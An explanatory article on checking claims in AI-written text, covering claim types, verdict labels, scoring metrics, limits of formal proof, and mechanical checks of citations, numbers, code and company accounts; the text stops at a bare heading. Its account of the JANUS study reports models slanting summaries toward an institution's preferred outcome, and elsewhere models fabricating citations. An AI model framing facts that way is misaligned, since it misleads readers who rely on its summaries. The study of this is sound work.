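# Verifying claims in open text written by AI

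## What is a claim in open text, and how is a checker scored?

Claim verification means deciding whether the statements in a text are right and how good the evidence for them is. Fact-checking organisations do this by hand for public statements. Language models now write medical advice, policy briefings and engineering assessments far faster than people can check them by hand, so much research aims to automate the work. Mathematics has a very reliable tool for this called a proof checker. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Nothing comparable exists for ordinary prose, so the usual substitute is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or verifies text.

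Many people already rely on such text. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health purposes and a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026. OpenAI counted more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT health questions in July 2026, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

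### Kinds of claim

Here is an invented passage, of the sort a hospital manager might get from a chatbot:

> A trial of 1,200 patients found that drug B cut strokes by 30% compared with drug A [1]. Hospitals should switch to drug B, which will save the health service £40 million a year.

A claim is a statement that can be right or wrong, or better or worse supported, and these two sentences contain at least five kinds. The citation marker implies that a source exists. "1,200" and "30%" are reported numbers, which are right if they match the trial report. "Cut" is a causal conclusion that the drug, rather than luck or a difference between the patient groups, produced the drop in strokes. "Hospitals should switch" is a recommendation, which depends on costs and priorities as well as facts. The £40 million is a forecast, so nobody can look it up yet.

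Each kind of claim needs a different check. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a system that labels every claim in a financial memo with its kind and the evidence it needs. Checking a percentage change means redoing the arithmetic from figures in the source. Checking a causal claim, typically worded as "driven by", means determining whether the sources explicitly support that explanation. A causal claim can pass this check and still be false, because a company's filing may well mistakenly credit its sales growth to a new product.

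Many researchers define a claim more narrowly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) borrows a test under which a claim is verifiable only if it is specific, unambiguous and free of subjective judgement. Speculation about the future fails the test unless the sentence contains an explicit condition. The recommendation about drug B therefore fails and, on a strict reading, so does the forecast. The forecast would pass if the writer had put "if hospitals switch to drug B, the health service will save £40 million a year". A factuality score for this passage could therefore cover only the first sentence, even though the manager acts on the second.

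Another way to sort claims is by where their evidence is. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports written by AI agents, separates claims that need outside evidence from those that do not, such as common knowledge or a recap of the report's own content. When a claim needs evidence, its source may be right beside it, elsewhere in the report, or missing, as with the £40 million.

### Truth, support and misleading texts

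Three questions about the drug B passage are easy to confuse: whether a claim in it is true, whether the cited source supports that claim, and whether the passage as a whole is misleading.

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Drug B may cut strokes by 30%, for example, while the link leads to a paper about another drug. A citation can also support a false claim, for instance if the cited paper reports the 30% figure because its statisticians made a mistake.

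Published scores often blur the difference between a false claim and an unsupported one. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 language models. Among the 11 closed models, all since superseded, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on the right topic. Scores on the third measure, which the paper calls "Fact Check" or factual accuracy, ranged from 39% to 77%. A citation scores zero on that measure if the page contradicts the claim, lacks it, or leaves it uncertain. So the cited pages failed to support 23% to 61% of the statements, depending on the model, but some of those statements may still be true.

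The meaning of "hallucination" also varies between papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses it for sources that do not exist, and treats a real source that fails to support the claim as a separate fault. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of claims that do not appear in the sources cited for them.

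Checking whether a claim is true, as opposed to supported by a source, still mostly means looking for more support. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites an ethnography of American fact-checkers, who can rarely compare a claim with the world directly and so settle it by reconciling it with a web of accepted sources. In practice, "true" tends to mean that a claim agrees with the best evidence anyone could find, regardless of what the author cited.

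A text can pass both tests and still mislead. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one warranted by the evidence and context, regardless of whether the individual statements are true. Suppose the trial also recorded more serious bleeding among patients on drug B. The first sentence of the passage would still be true and properly cited, but a manager who relied on it would not know about the bleeding.

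Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how language models do this. They wrote 160 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and public policy, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the same six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as higher enrolment. When writing for the institution, the models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts, but they moved favourable facts earlier and slanted the wording towards the institution's goal. The paper's example of slanted wording is calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". On a framing scale from −1 to 1, every model shifted in the institution's favour, by 0.15 to 0.30. A checker that assessed each claim in those summaries separately would find little wrong.

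### Verdicts

Most checkers choose among three verdicts. "Supported" means that the evidence states or entails the claim, so the claim must be true if the evidence is. "Contradicted", or "refuted" in many papers, means that the evidence is incompatible with the claim. "Not enough evidence" covers everything else. In the drug B example, the number is supported if the cited paper gives a reduction of 30%, and contradicted if it gives 13%. If the link opens a page that describes the trial's design but not its results, there is not enough evidence.

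Checkers easily confuse the last two verdicts. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study in which a language model writes out its knowledge as an encyclopedia, gives its judge worked examples and a strict rule to return "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that conflicts with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claimed date is 1850. Without the rule, a naive judge treats missing evidence as refutation and inflates the count of false claims. The distinction also affects what to do next, since a contradicted number needs correcting, while a number without evidence needs a better search and may turn out to be correct.

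A checker that has the whole of a document can refute a claim about it by showing that the claimed content is missing. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of peer reviewers' claims about manuscripts, uses the label "not supported" both when the manuscript contradicts the claimed content and when that content is demonstrably absent. If the full report of the drug B trial has no data on strokes, the claim that the trial found a 30% cut in strokes is wrong, though the drug's effect on strokes remains an open question.

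The label "not enough evidence" also covers several different outcomes. It can mean that the search found nothing, that good sources disagree, or that the judge's reply was invalid. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", which is converted to "not enough information" on datasets that allow only three. The программа also returns "not enough information" whenever the judge's reply breaks one of its rules, for example when the judge calls a claim supported without pointing to any passage that it rated as supporting with at least 0.6 confidence. Human fact-checking organisations use their own scales, some with five points and some with six, and Kekatos and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to convert one into another.

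### Scoring

Researchers score a checker by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. For example, an AI-written report might contain 200 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker might be right about 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones. In this simplified example, the checker can only flag a claim or pass it.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
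|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Checker passes | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The checker's accuracy, the share of all claims it gets right, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. A checker that passes every claim without reading it gets 190 right, or 95%.

The lazy checker, which passes everything, is clearly worse. Recall is the share of false claims that a checker flags, and here it is 9 out of 10, against zero for the lazy checker. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, which here is 9 out of 28, or 32%, so about two out of three flags are false alarms. Passing a false or unsupported claim is a false acceptance. The checker does this once, which is 10% of the false claims but only 0.6% of the claims it passes. One claim in 20 was false before the check, compared with one in 172 among the passed claims, an improvement that accuracy doesn't show.

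The precision is low because of the base rate, which is the share of claims that are false. When 95% of claims are true, even a small error rate on true claims can produce more false alarms than there are false claims to find. If half of the 200 claims had been false, the same checker would have had a precision of 90%. Test sets are often more balanced than real text. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news answers, has far more supported claims than unsupported ones in its full data, so its designers raised the unsupported share of the test set to 20%. This was reasonable, because a test with very few unsupported claims is a poor measure of whether a checker can catch them. But the checker above would have a precision of 69% at 20%, which overstates how precise it would be at 5%.

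A checker's score also depends on which class a paper counts as "positive." If true claims are the positives, the same checker has a precision of 171 out of 172, or 99%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case with 1,000 items, 83 of which contained violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, at 90% to 85%. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which averages the share of violations caught and the share of clean items passed, and so does not depend on the base rate. On this measure judge A scores higher, at 81% to 75%, and on the 200 claims above the checker scores 90% and the lazy one 50%. Balanced accuracy is clearly better than plain accuracy, but it leaves out the workload that false alarms create. Judge A's 16 extra catches came with 64 extra false alarms,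 which is probably a good trade when checking a drug dose but may not be when a miss does less harm.

Another common score is kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, or 85%. Given how often each calls a trace abnormal, they would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is 0.69.

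The checker above flags 14% of claims, and 5% of all claims are false. Chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95, or about 0.82, and kappa is 0.43. The lazy checker, which passes everything, gets a kappa of exactly 0, as it should. This is Cohen's kappa, one of several versions. Another version sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if each rater tossed a fair coin. It gives the checker 0.80 and the lazy checker 0.90, which again ranks the lazy checker higher.

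Cohen's kappa moves with the base rate too: the same checker would score 0.80 if half the claims were false. Still, it is a useful antidote to raw percentages. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), LLM judges that matched the reference labels 80% to 85% of the time on one popular benchmark had a kappa of only about 0.48. (The paper puts chance agreement there at about a third, which cannot be right, because the formula would then give at least 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 implies chance agreement above 60%.)

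Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. For open text, the truth often isn't known, and the reference label can itself be wrong. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) audits VeriScore, an automatic checker that compares claims with web evidence. Human annotators judged a sample of claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with one another, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A new checker scored against VeriScore's labels would therefore be marked wrong for accepting some claims that the annotators would also accept.

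## Why can't claims in medicine, policy and engineering be checked like proofs?

### What a proof checker does

A proof checker such as Lean needs both the statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2j and 2k, because an even number is twice some whole number. Their sum, 2j + 2k, equals 2(j + k), which is also twice a whole number. Each step applies a definition or a rule of arithmetic. If the author had written 2(jk) instead of 2(j + k), the kernel would reject the proof at that line. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author, even when the author is a language model that has produced millions of lines nobody has read.

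This now works on a very large scale. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

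The work exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record that are more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a problem in a published argument for the theorem, and their own proof takes another route to avoid it. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

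An anonymous post that circulated in the autumn of 2026 shows what readers lack without a proof checker. Its author had two AI agents redo analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, had a third check the results, and reported several problems. The author shared no data or code, according to *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026), and Zucman called the promotion of the post a hit job. An anonymous Lean proof would be as convincing as a signed one because anyone could run it, but readers of this audit had nothing to run and had to decide whom to believe.

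Even in mathematics, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to check that this is the statement the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The botched version is false because it covers all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

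An expert can easily spot that slip, but other slips may be harder to spot. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's main statement means, and Xena reported knowing of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. According to the blog, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof. Even with these weaknesses, there is far less to check than 15,000 pages of argument. For a claim about unemployment or a drug, though, writing the formal statement may be most of the work.

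### Obstacles that better tools could shrink

Kekatos and colleagues, whose survey of formal methods appeared in the last section, work through the sentence "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." If the unemployment rate went from 5.0% to 4.5%, it fell by 10% of its starting value but only by half a percentage point. The sentence might also refer to the number of people out of work, which can move differently from the rate if the labour force grows. "During 2025" might compare January with December, or the average for 2025 with the average for 2024, and the figures might or might not be seasonally adjusted. Somebody has to choose among these readings before a proof checker can check the claim.

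Some vague words, such as "match", are harder to replace. In November 2026 a post on X presented 872 "major errors" that its author had found by using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 659 astrophysics papers in detail. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) recounts how the astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of them. The first was a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he saw no error. (He co-authored a paper that criticises the same claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend it.) A few cases can't show how many of the 872 errors are real, but this dispute is about how close a simulation must come to observations to count as a match, and astrophysics has no kernel that could settle that.

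Nobody seems to have built a general tool for turning such sentences into precise ones. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works published up to the end of August 2026 and compared them with the nine stages of professional fact-checking. Fact-checkers monitor public debate, select claims, match them with claims already checked, construct a checkable version, gather evidence, reach a verdict, justify it, correct it if necessary, and intervene in how the claim spreads. None of the 121 works formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form or how to correct a published verdict. Software routinely matches claims and justifies verdicts, but without any stated criterion for when its output is correct.

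The gap is probably real, but the reviewers may have missed relevant work because they followed citations outward from a starting set instead of screening every paper in the field. Of the 121 works, 30 apply a formal or certifiable method directly to fact-checking or a related problem, and 57 offer adaptable methods from other fields. Since many of the necessary methods already exist, the reviewers conclude that the main thing missing is a specification of what a fact-checking system should guarantee.

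Their suggested first step is a formal language for the scope of a claim. A writer would have to specify the population, the time interval, the measure and the version of the data, and a program could then decide whether the data satisfy the claim. This would resolve most of the problems in the Cyprus sentence. An AI author could fill in those fields as it writes, while it has the data. The danger, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, is a wrong translation. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas hold, checks only the formula it receives, so a wrong translation can produce what Kekatos and colleagues call a "confidently wrong certificate". If a theorem is mistranslated into a false statement, that statement at least has no proof, but a mistranslated claim about unemployment may well be true, and then it will pass.

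Evidence also changes after a checker gives its verdict. Statistical offices revise their figures, so the Cyprus claim could be true on the figures published in January and false on the revised ones in June. The next trial may show that a dose matching the current guideline for children is wrong. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, because adding a premise to a valid proof leaves it valid.

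Fact-checking organisations revise their published verdicts by hand, dozens of times a year. Logicians have spent four decades on a theory of belief revision, which describes how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that applies this theory to an archive of fact-checks, and they caution that newsroom corrections involve editorial rules and version histories that it doesn't cover. Much of the difficulty seems to be in keeping records, which software does well. If each claim in a briefing were tagged with the version of the data behind it, a program could flag the claim whenever the data changed. But those records would not be enough to decide whether a new trial outweighs three older ones.

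### Obstacles in the nature of the claim

Suppose an engineer writes that a steel beam with a six-metre span can carry 100 kilonewtons, the weight of about ten tonnes, at its midpoint. The bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is the load times the span divided by four:

M = 100 × 6 / 4 = 150 kilonewton-metres

Dividing the bending moment by the section modulus, which measures how well the beam's shape resists bending, gives the stress in the steel. With a modulus of 600 cubic centimetres, the stress is 250 megapascals. The steel starts to deform permanently at 355 megapascals, so the beam is strong enough if we ignore its own weight.

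A proof checker could certify all of that. But the 600 comes from a drawing and the 355 from a supplier's certificate. If rust has reduced the modulus to 400 cubic centimetres, the stress is 375 megapascals and the beam bends permanently, even though the derivation from the original numbers is still valid. An engineer's premises are observations and can't be stipulated like a mathematician's axioms, so somebody has to inspect the beam. No rule of inference can replace that inspection, though sensors can make it easier.

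Observations often support a claim without entailing it. Suppose 1% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases and also gives a positive result for 5% of the patients without it. After one positive result, the probability that a patient has the disease is

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

If the tests err independently, a second positive result raises the probability that the patient has the disease to about 77%, and a third raises it to about 98%. More positive results bring the probability closer to 100%, but "the patient has the disease" never follows from them the way a theorem follows from axioms. A program can check the arithmetic, but whether 77% is enough to start treatment depends on how dangerous the treatment is and how dangerous it would be to wait.

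A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Suppose a council puts speed cameras at the ten junctions that had the most crashes last year, and crashes there fall from 60 to 45. A policy briefing reports that the cameras cut crashes by 25%. Arithmetic confirms the 25% fall, but checking whether the cameras caused it requires an estimate of how many crashes there would have been without them. Junctions chosen after an unusually bad year tend to have fewer crashes the next year even without cameras, so the cameras probably didn't cause the whole fall.

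Researchers can estimate the missing number from similar junctions without cameras. Choosing at random which junctions get cameras would be better still. Researchers can also use the formal mathematics of causal inference to derive the size of an effect from data, once somebody has specified which factors influence which. That specification is another premise about the world, and the data often can't confirm it. A good experiment can leave very little doubt about a causal claim, but it does so by producing new evidence, which checking the briefing can't supply.

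People can agree on every fact and still disagree about a recommendation. Suppose that screening 1,000 people for a cancer prevents one death and leads to 50 unnecessary biopsies. Two doctors may accept both numbers and still differ on whether to offer the screening, because they weigh the death against the biopsies differently. More data on screening would not settle their disagreement. A writer can make the recommendation conditional ("if preventing one death is worth 50 unnecessary biopsies, offer screening"), and a program can then check whether it follows from the numbers. This is an improvement because readers can see the value judgement, but they still have to decide whether they share it.

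A checker can't confirm a forecast until the outcome is known. Suppose an engineering report predicts that a flood wall will hold for 50 years, and that the wall can withstand anything smaller than a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. The chance of at least one flood of that size or larger is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, if the years are independent and the climate stays the same. A checker can confirm the calculation and point out that the report sounds too confident, but it can't find out in advance whether the wall will hold. Even 50 years without such a flood wouldn't refute the 40% figure, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability.

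### Sound claims that mislead

A text might have precise terms, true premises and valid logic and still mislead its readers. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical logic-based checker that is given only the fact that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It then checks the claim that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries. The checker accepts the claim because, in logic, "A" entails "A or B". But people who hear "A or B" usually take B to be a real possibility, and the checker has no evidence about other countries.

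Another of their examples is the claim that tariffs for France will go up 10% if interest rates do not decrease. The claim is logically true, because the tariffs will go up whatever happens to interest rates. But many readers would conclude that a rate cut would stop the increase.

Omissions can mislead readers because of the same reading habit. "The pump passed all 12 of its pressure tests" is true even if the pump failed its heat test, but an engineer who reads it will probably assume there were no failures worth mentioning. A manager reading about drug B, in the last section's example, would assume the same about serious bleeding.

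Kekatos and colleagues accept that this limits the methods they survey, because a fact-checker's job includes catching claims that are technically true but misleading. They think the objection is weaker for arithmetic. That seems right for a simple sum, but it is less clear for a percentage in a briefing, where readers may take "fell by 10%" to mean ten percentage points.

A stricter logical test would not help much, because ordinary reasoning also departs from formal logic in harmless ways. Most people told that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates would conclude that it may also leave them unchanged. This inference is good but does not follow in standard logic, so a checker that required logical soundness would reject it.

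Chan and colleagues propose instead using what a language model has learned about ordinary speech to list the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim. A formal system would check each conclusion, and the claim's score would be the share that pass. For the tariff claim, the list would include the conclusion that tariffs may rise for other countries, which would fail. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and they concede that the model may invent irrelevant conclusions. The method might also catch some omissions, since the conclusion "the pump has no known failures" would fail when checked against the full test records. But the checker would need those records, and nothing in the text indicates that they are needed. Readers also differ in what they infer, so tools can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it.

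### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Developers can measure and train AI much more easily on tasks that a program can grade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is therefore progressing rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, with a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. For open-ended work, they cite a test of whether AI agents can do AI research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

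AI has become strong at work that a program can verify, as the Axiom project and recent results in physics show. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished, research-level theoretical physics problems with verifiable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

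The gap may be partly due to how people grade the work. A physics problem has a final answer, so any improvement in the model soon shows up in its score. A reviewer who can only accept or reject papers will reject both a terrible paper and a nearly good one, so agents could improve a great deal before anyone accepted their work. Also, the study with the rejected papers dates from July 2026 and the physics result from October, so they may not describe the same generation of models. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to test successive models on both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues call theirs first results and plan to repeat the tests regularly.

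This reply casts more doubt on whether the gap is "growing" than on whether it is a "chasm". The rejections were clear-cut, and there is a good reason to expect a gap, since a program can grade millions of practice attempts at problems with known answers, while expert judgement of a research paper is slow and expensive. The Axiom project was long and messy, and the published sources contained errors, but it isn't a counterexample because people directed the agents and the kernel could reject any faulty step. An agent writing a policy briefing gets no such feedback, so a model's success in mathematics is weak evidence that its briefings are reliable.

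## Which parts of a text can still be checked mechanically?

A program can test some of the things a briefing depends on, even though nobody can turn most of the briefing into a formal proof. For the drug B passage in the first section, it can look up the cited trial, compare the passage's numbers with the trial report and redo the arithmetic. If the writer used code, it can rerun the code. If a written rule, such as a hospital's purchasing policy, governs the conclusion, a logic solver may be able to work out whether the rule permits the conclusion.

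### References and quotations

To check a reference, a program extracts the title, the authors and any DOI (a permanent code for a publication), then looks for a matching record in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. A search can miss a real work, because the databases have gaps and authors make mistakes in their references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers from computational linguistics conferences, therefore counts a reference as invented only if a search finds no corresponding work, or if the closest match differs in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors.

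In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference-checking programs on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, broken DOIs and works they couldn't verify.

| Program | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
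| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. Its flags would be much less useful in ordinary papers, where far fewer references have problems. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that 1.9% of references in 2025 papers on SSRN, a repository used mainly by social scientists, were hallucinated. At that rate, if its error rates stayed the same, RefChecker would raise about 27 false alarms for every hallucinated reference it caught.

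Some of these errors arise before the search starts, because the programs misread references in PDF files. An AI system that writes a report could avoid this by supplying each DOI in a separate field. The checker would then only have to open the record and compare the titles.

Even a crude check seems worth running, because human readers miss invented references. *CheckIfExist* (2026), the paper that introduces one of the five programs, cites an analysis of more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The analysis found over 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers.

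In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a report by the consultancy KPMG was riddled with hallucinations. GPTZero, a company that searches documents for AI-generated errors, warned at the time that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. If most of KPMG's errors were hallucinated citations, someone could have caught them before publication by looking up each reference.

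Fabricated references are becoming more common, though it is unclear how common they are. An audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, found them in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, were hallucinated in 2025. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly one hallucinated reference for every seven papers, far more than the *Lancet* audit found.

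Different methods explain at least part of the gap. The *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would miss an invented reference that has neither. Zhao and colleagues counted titles that the databases didn't contain and subtracted the share that was normal before language models. Their figure may still include real works that the databases lack.

Quotations are easier to check if a program has the full text of the source. It searches for the exact words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, and shows the closest passage if it finds no match. An exact match can still distort the source. If a trial report states that "drug B did not significantly reduce strokes", a writer can quote the words "significantly reduce strokes" and pass the check. The program can display the whole sentence beside the quotation, but somebody has to decide whether the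 quotation is fair.

### Numbers

Suppose the trial gave each drug to 600 patients, and 20 of those on drug A had a stroke, against 14 of those on drug B. The risks are

20 / 600 = 3.33% and 14 / 600 = 2.33%

and the risk ratio is 14/20, or 0.70. That is a relative reduction of 30%, so the number in the passage is right. The absolute reduction is one percentage point, which means that doctors would have to give drug B instead of drug A to about 100 patients to prevent one stroke. A program can compute both figures and flag a text that confuses them.

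It can also work out how much the result might owe to luck. The usual 95% interval for a risk ratio starts from its logarithm, which here is −0.357. The standard error of that logarithm is

√(1/14 − 1/600 + 1/20 − 1/600) ≈ 0.344

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.030 and 0.317, which convert back to risk ratios of 0.36 and 1.37. So the data are compatible with drug B cutting strokes by 64% or raising them by 37%. The 30% is correct for these 1,200 patients, but the trial doesn't establish that drug B prevents strokes. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.87, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. Even then, no calculation on the counts could detect a flaw in how the doctors ran the trial.

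Arithmetic can also show what a forecast assumes. Suppose 40,000 patients a year would switch to drug B. If the one-point reduction is real, the switch would prevent 400 strokes, so a forecast saving of £40 million assumes that each prevented stroke saves £100,000 after any extra cost of the drug. A program can calculate that figure, and a hospital manager can judge whether it is plausible.

A checker can catch some wrong numbers without looking at the source. For example, the average of 20 whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 is wrong.

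### Rerunning code

When a result comes from code, a checker can rerun the code on the same data and compare the output with the text. A match confirms that the code produces the stated number, but the code may still perform the wrong analysis.

Some results are very hard to find but easy to confirm in this way. ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, relies on mathematical curves that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers behind the curves without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. According to rumour, an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling English sentences, perhaps a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise. Valsorda offered a prize to anyone who could find the original text in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic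 Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023).

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock.

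Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure in another program. The program starts the generator with a time in seconds, takes each 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed, and skips candidates that don't give a valid curve. When it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed that NIST published for the curve P-256.

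The chance of hitting a particular seed by luck is about 1 in 2¹²¹, which rules out coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and every published seed on Valsorda's list appears within the first 2¹³ candidates from its starting time. That makes at most 2³⁹ candidates out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. Readers can check the result by running the code, without having to trust Anthropic, Claude or Valsorda.

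Running the code doesn't answer every question. It produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found a good explanation for the missing half. It also doesn't show whether the NSA could have planted a backdoor, so Valsorda estimates how much freedom the agency had. Picking any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates would have given it barely 30 bits, or about a billion options. The technique that cryptographers had worried about used 70 bits. The argument is convincing, but readers have to follow the reasoning themselves because there is no code to run for it.

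### Company accounts

A logic solver can check whether a conclusion follows from stated facts or rules. The usual procedure is to extract a statement from the text, translate it into a formula and give the formula to the solver, which returns a verdict and sometimes a counterexample.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, apply this to answers that language models give about company accounts. One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 fiscal year. A language model works out which figures and which formula the question calls for. The program then takes the figures from XBRL, the machine-readable tags in company filings. It accepts a formula only from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, and never from the answer under test. Apple reported $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration,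 so the solver receives

x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, v = x₁ + x₂, |v − answer| ≤ 0.5

An answer of 62,151 satisfies all four conditions. If the model had swapped two digits and written 62,511, the conditions could not all hold, and the solver would report which ones conflict. When the program can't find a figure or a formula, it gives no verdict.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions that they built from filings. In one comparison, 92 of the 600 answers were wrong. VeriFin accepted none of them, while the other checkers accepted between 6 and all 92. This test favors VeriFin because the questions come from the same calculation tags that VeriFin uses to find formulas. But VeriFin also accepted none of the wrong answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave to 403 questions from an existing dataset, while an LLM judge accepted 31. However, VeriFin abstained on 80 of the 403 questions.

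As models improve, false rejections become the bigger problem. GPT-5.5 got three of the 600 filing questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three, but it also rejected 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were mistakes. The LLM judge accepted one of the three wrong answers and rejected slightly more correct ones than VeriFin did. VeriFin rejected some correct answers because it set up the wrong problem, for example by comparing a correct figure for 2025 with the accounts for 2026.

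*FinVerify* (2026), a related system, warns that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion. The solver confirms that a number agrees with the filing, but the filing may be wrong.

### Written rules

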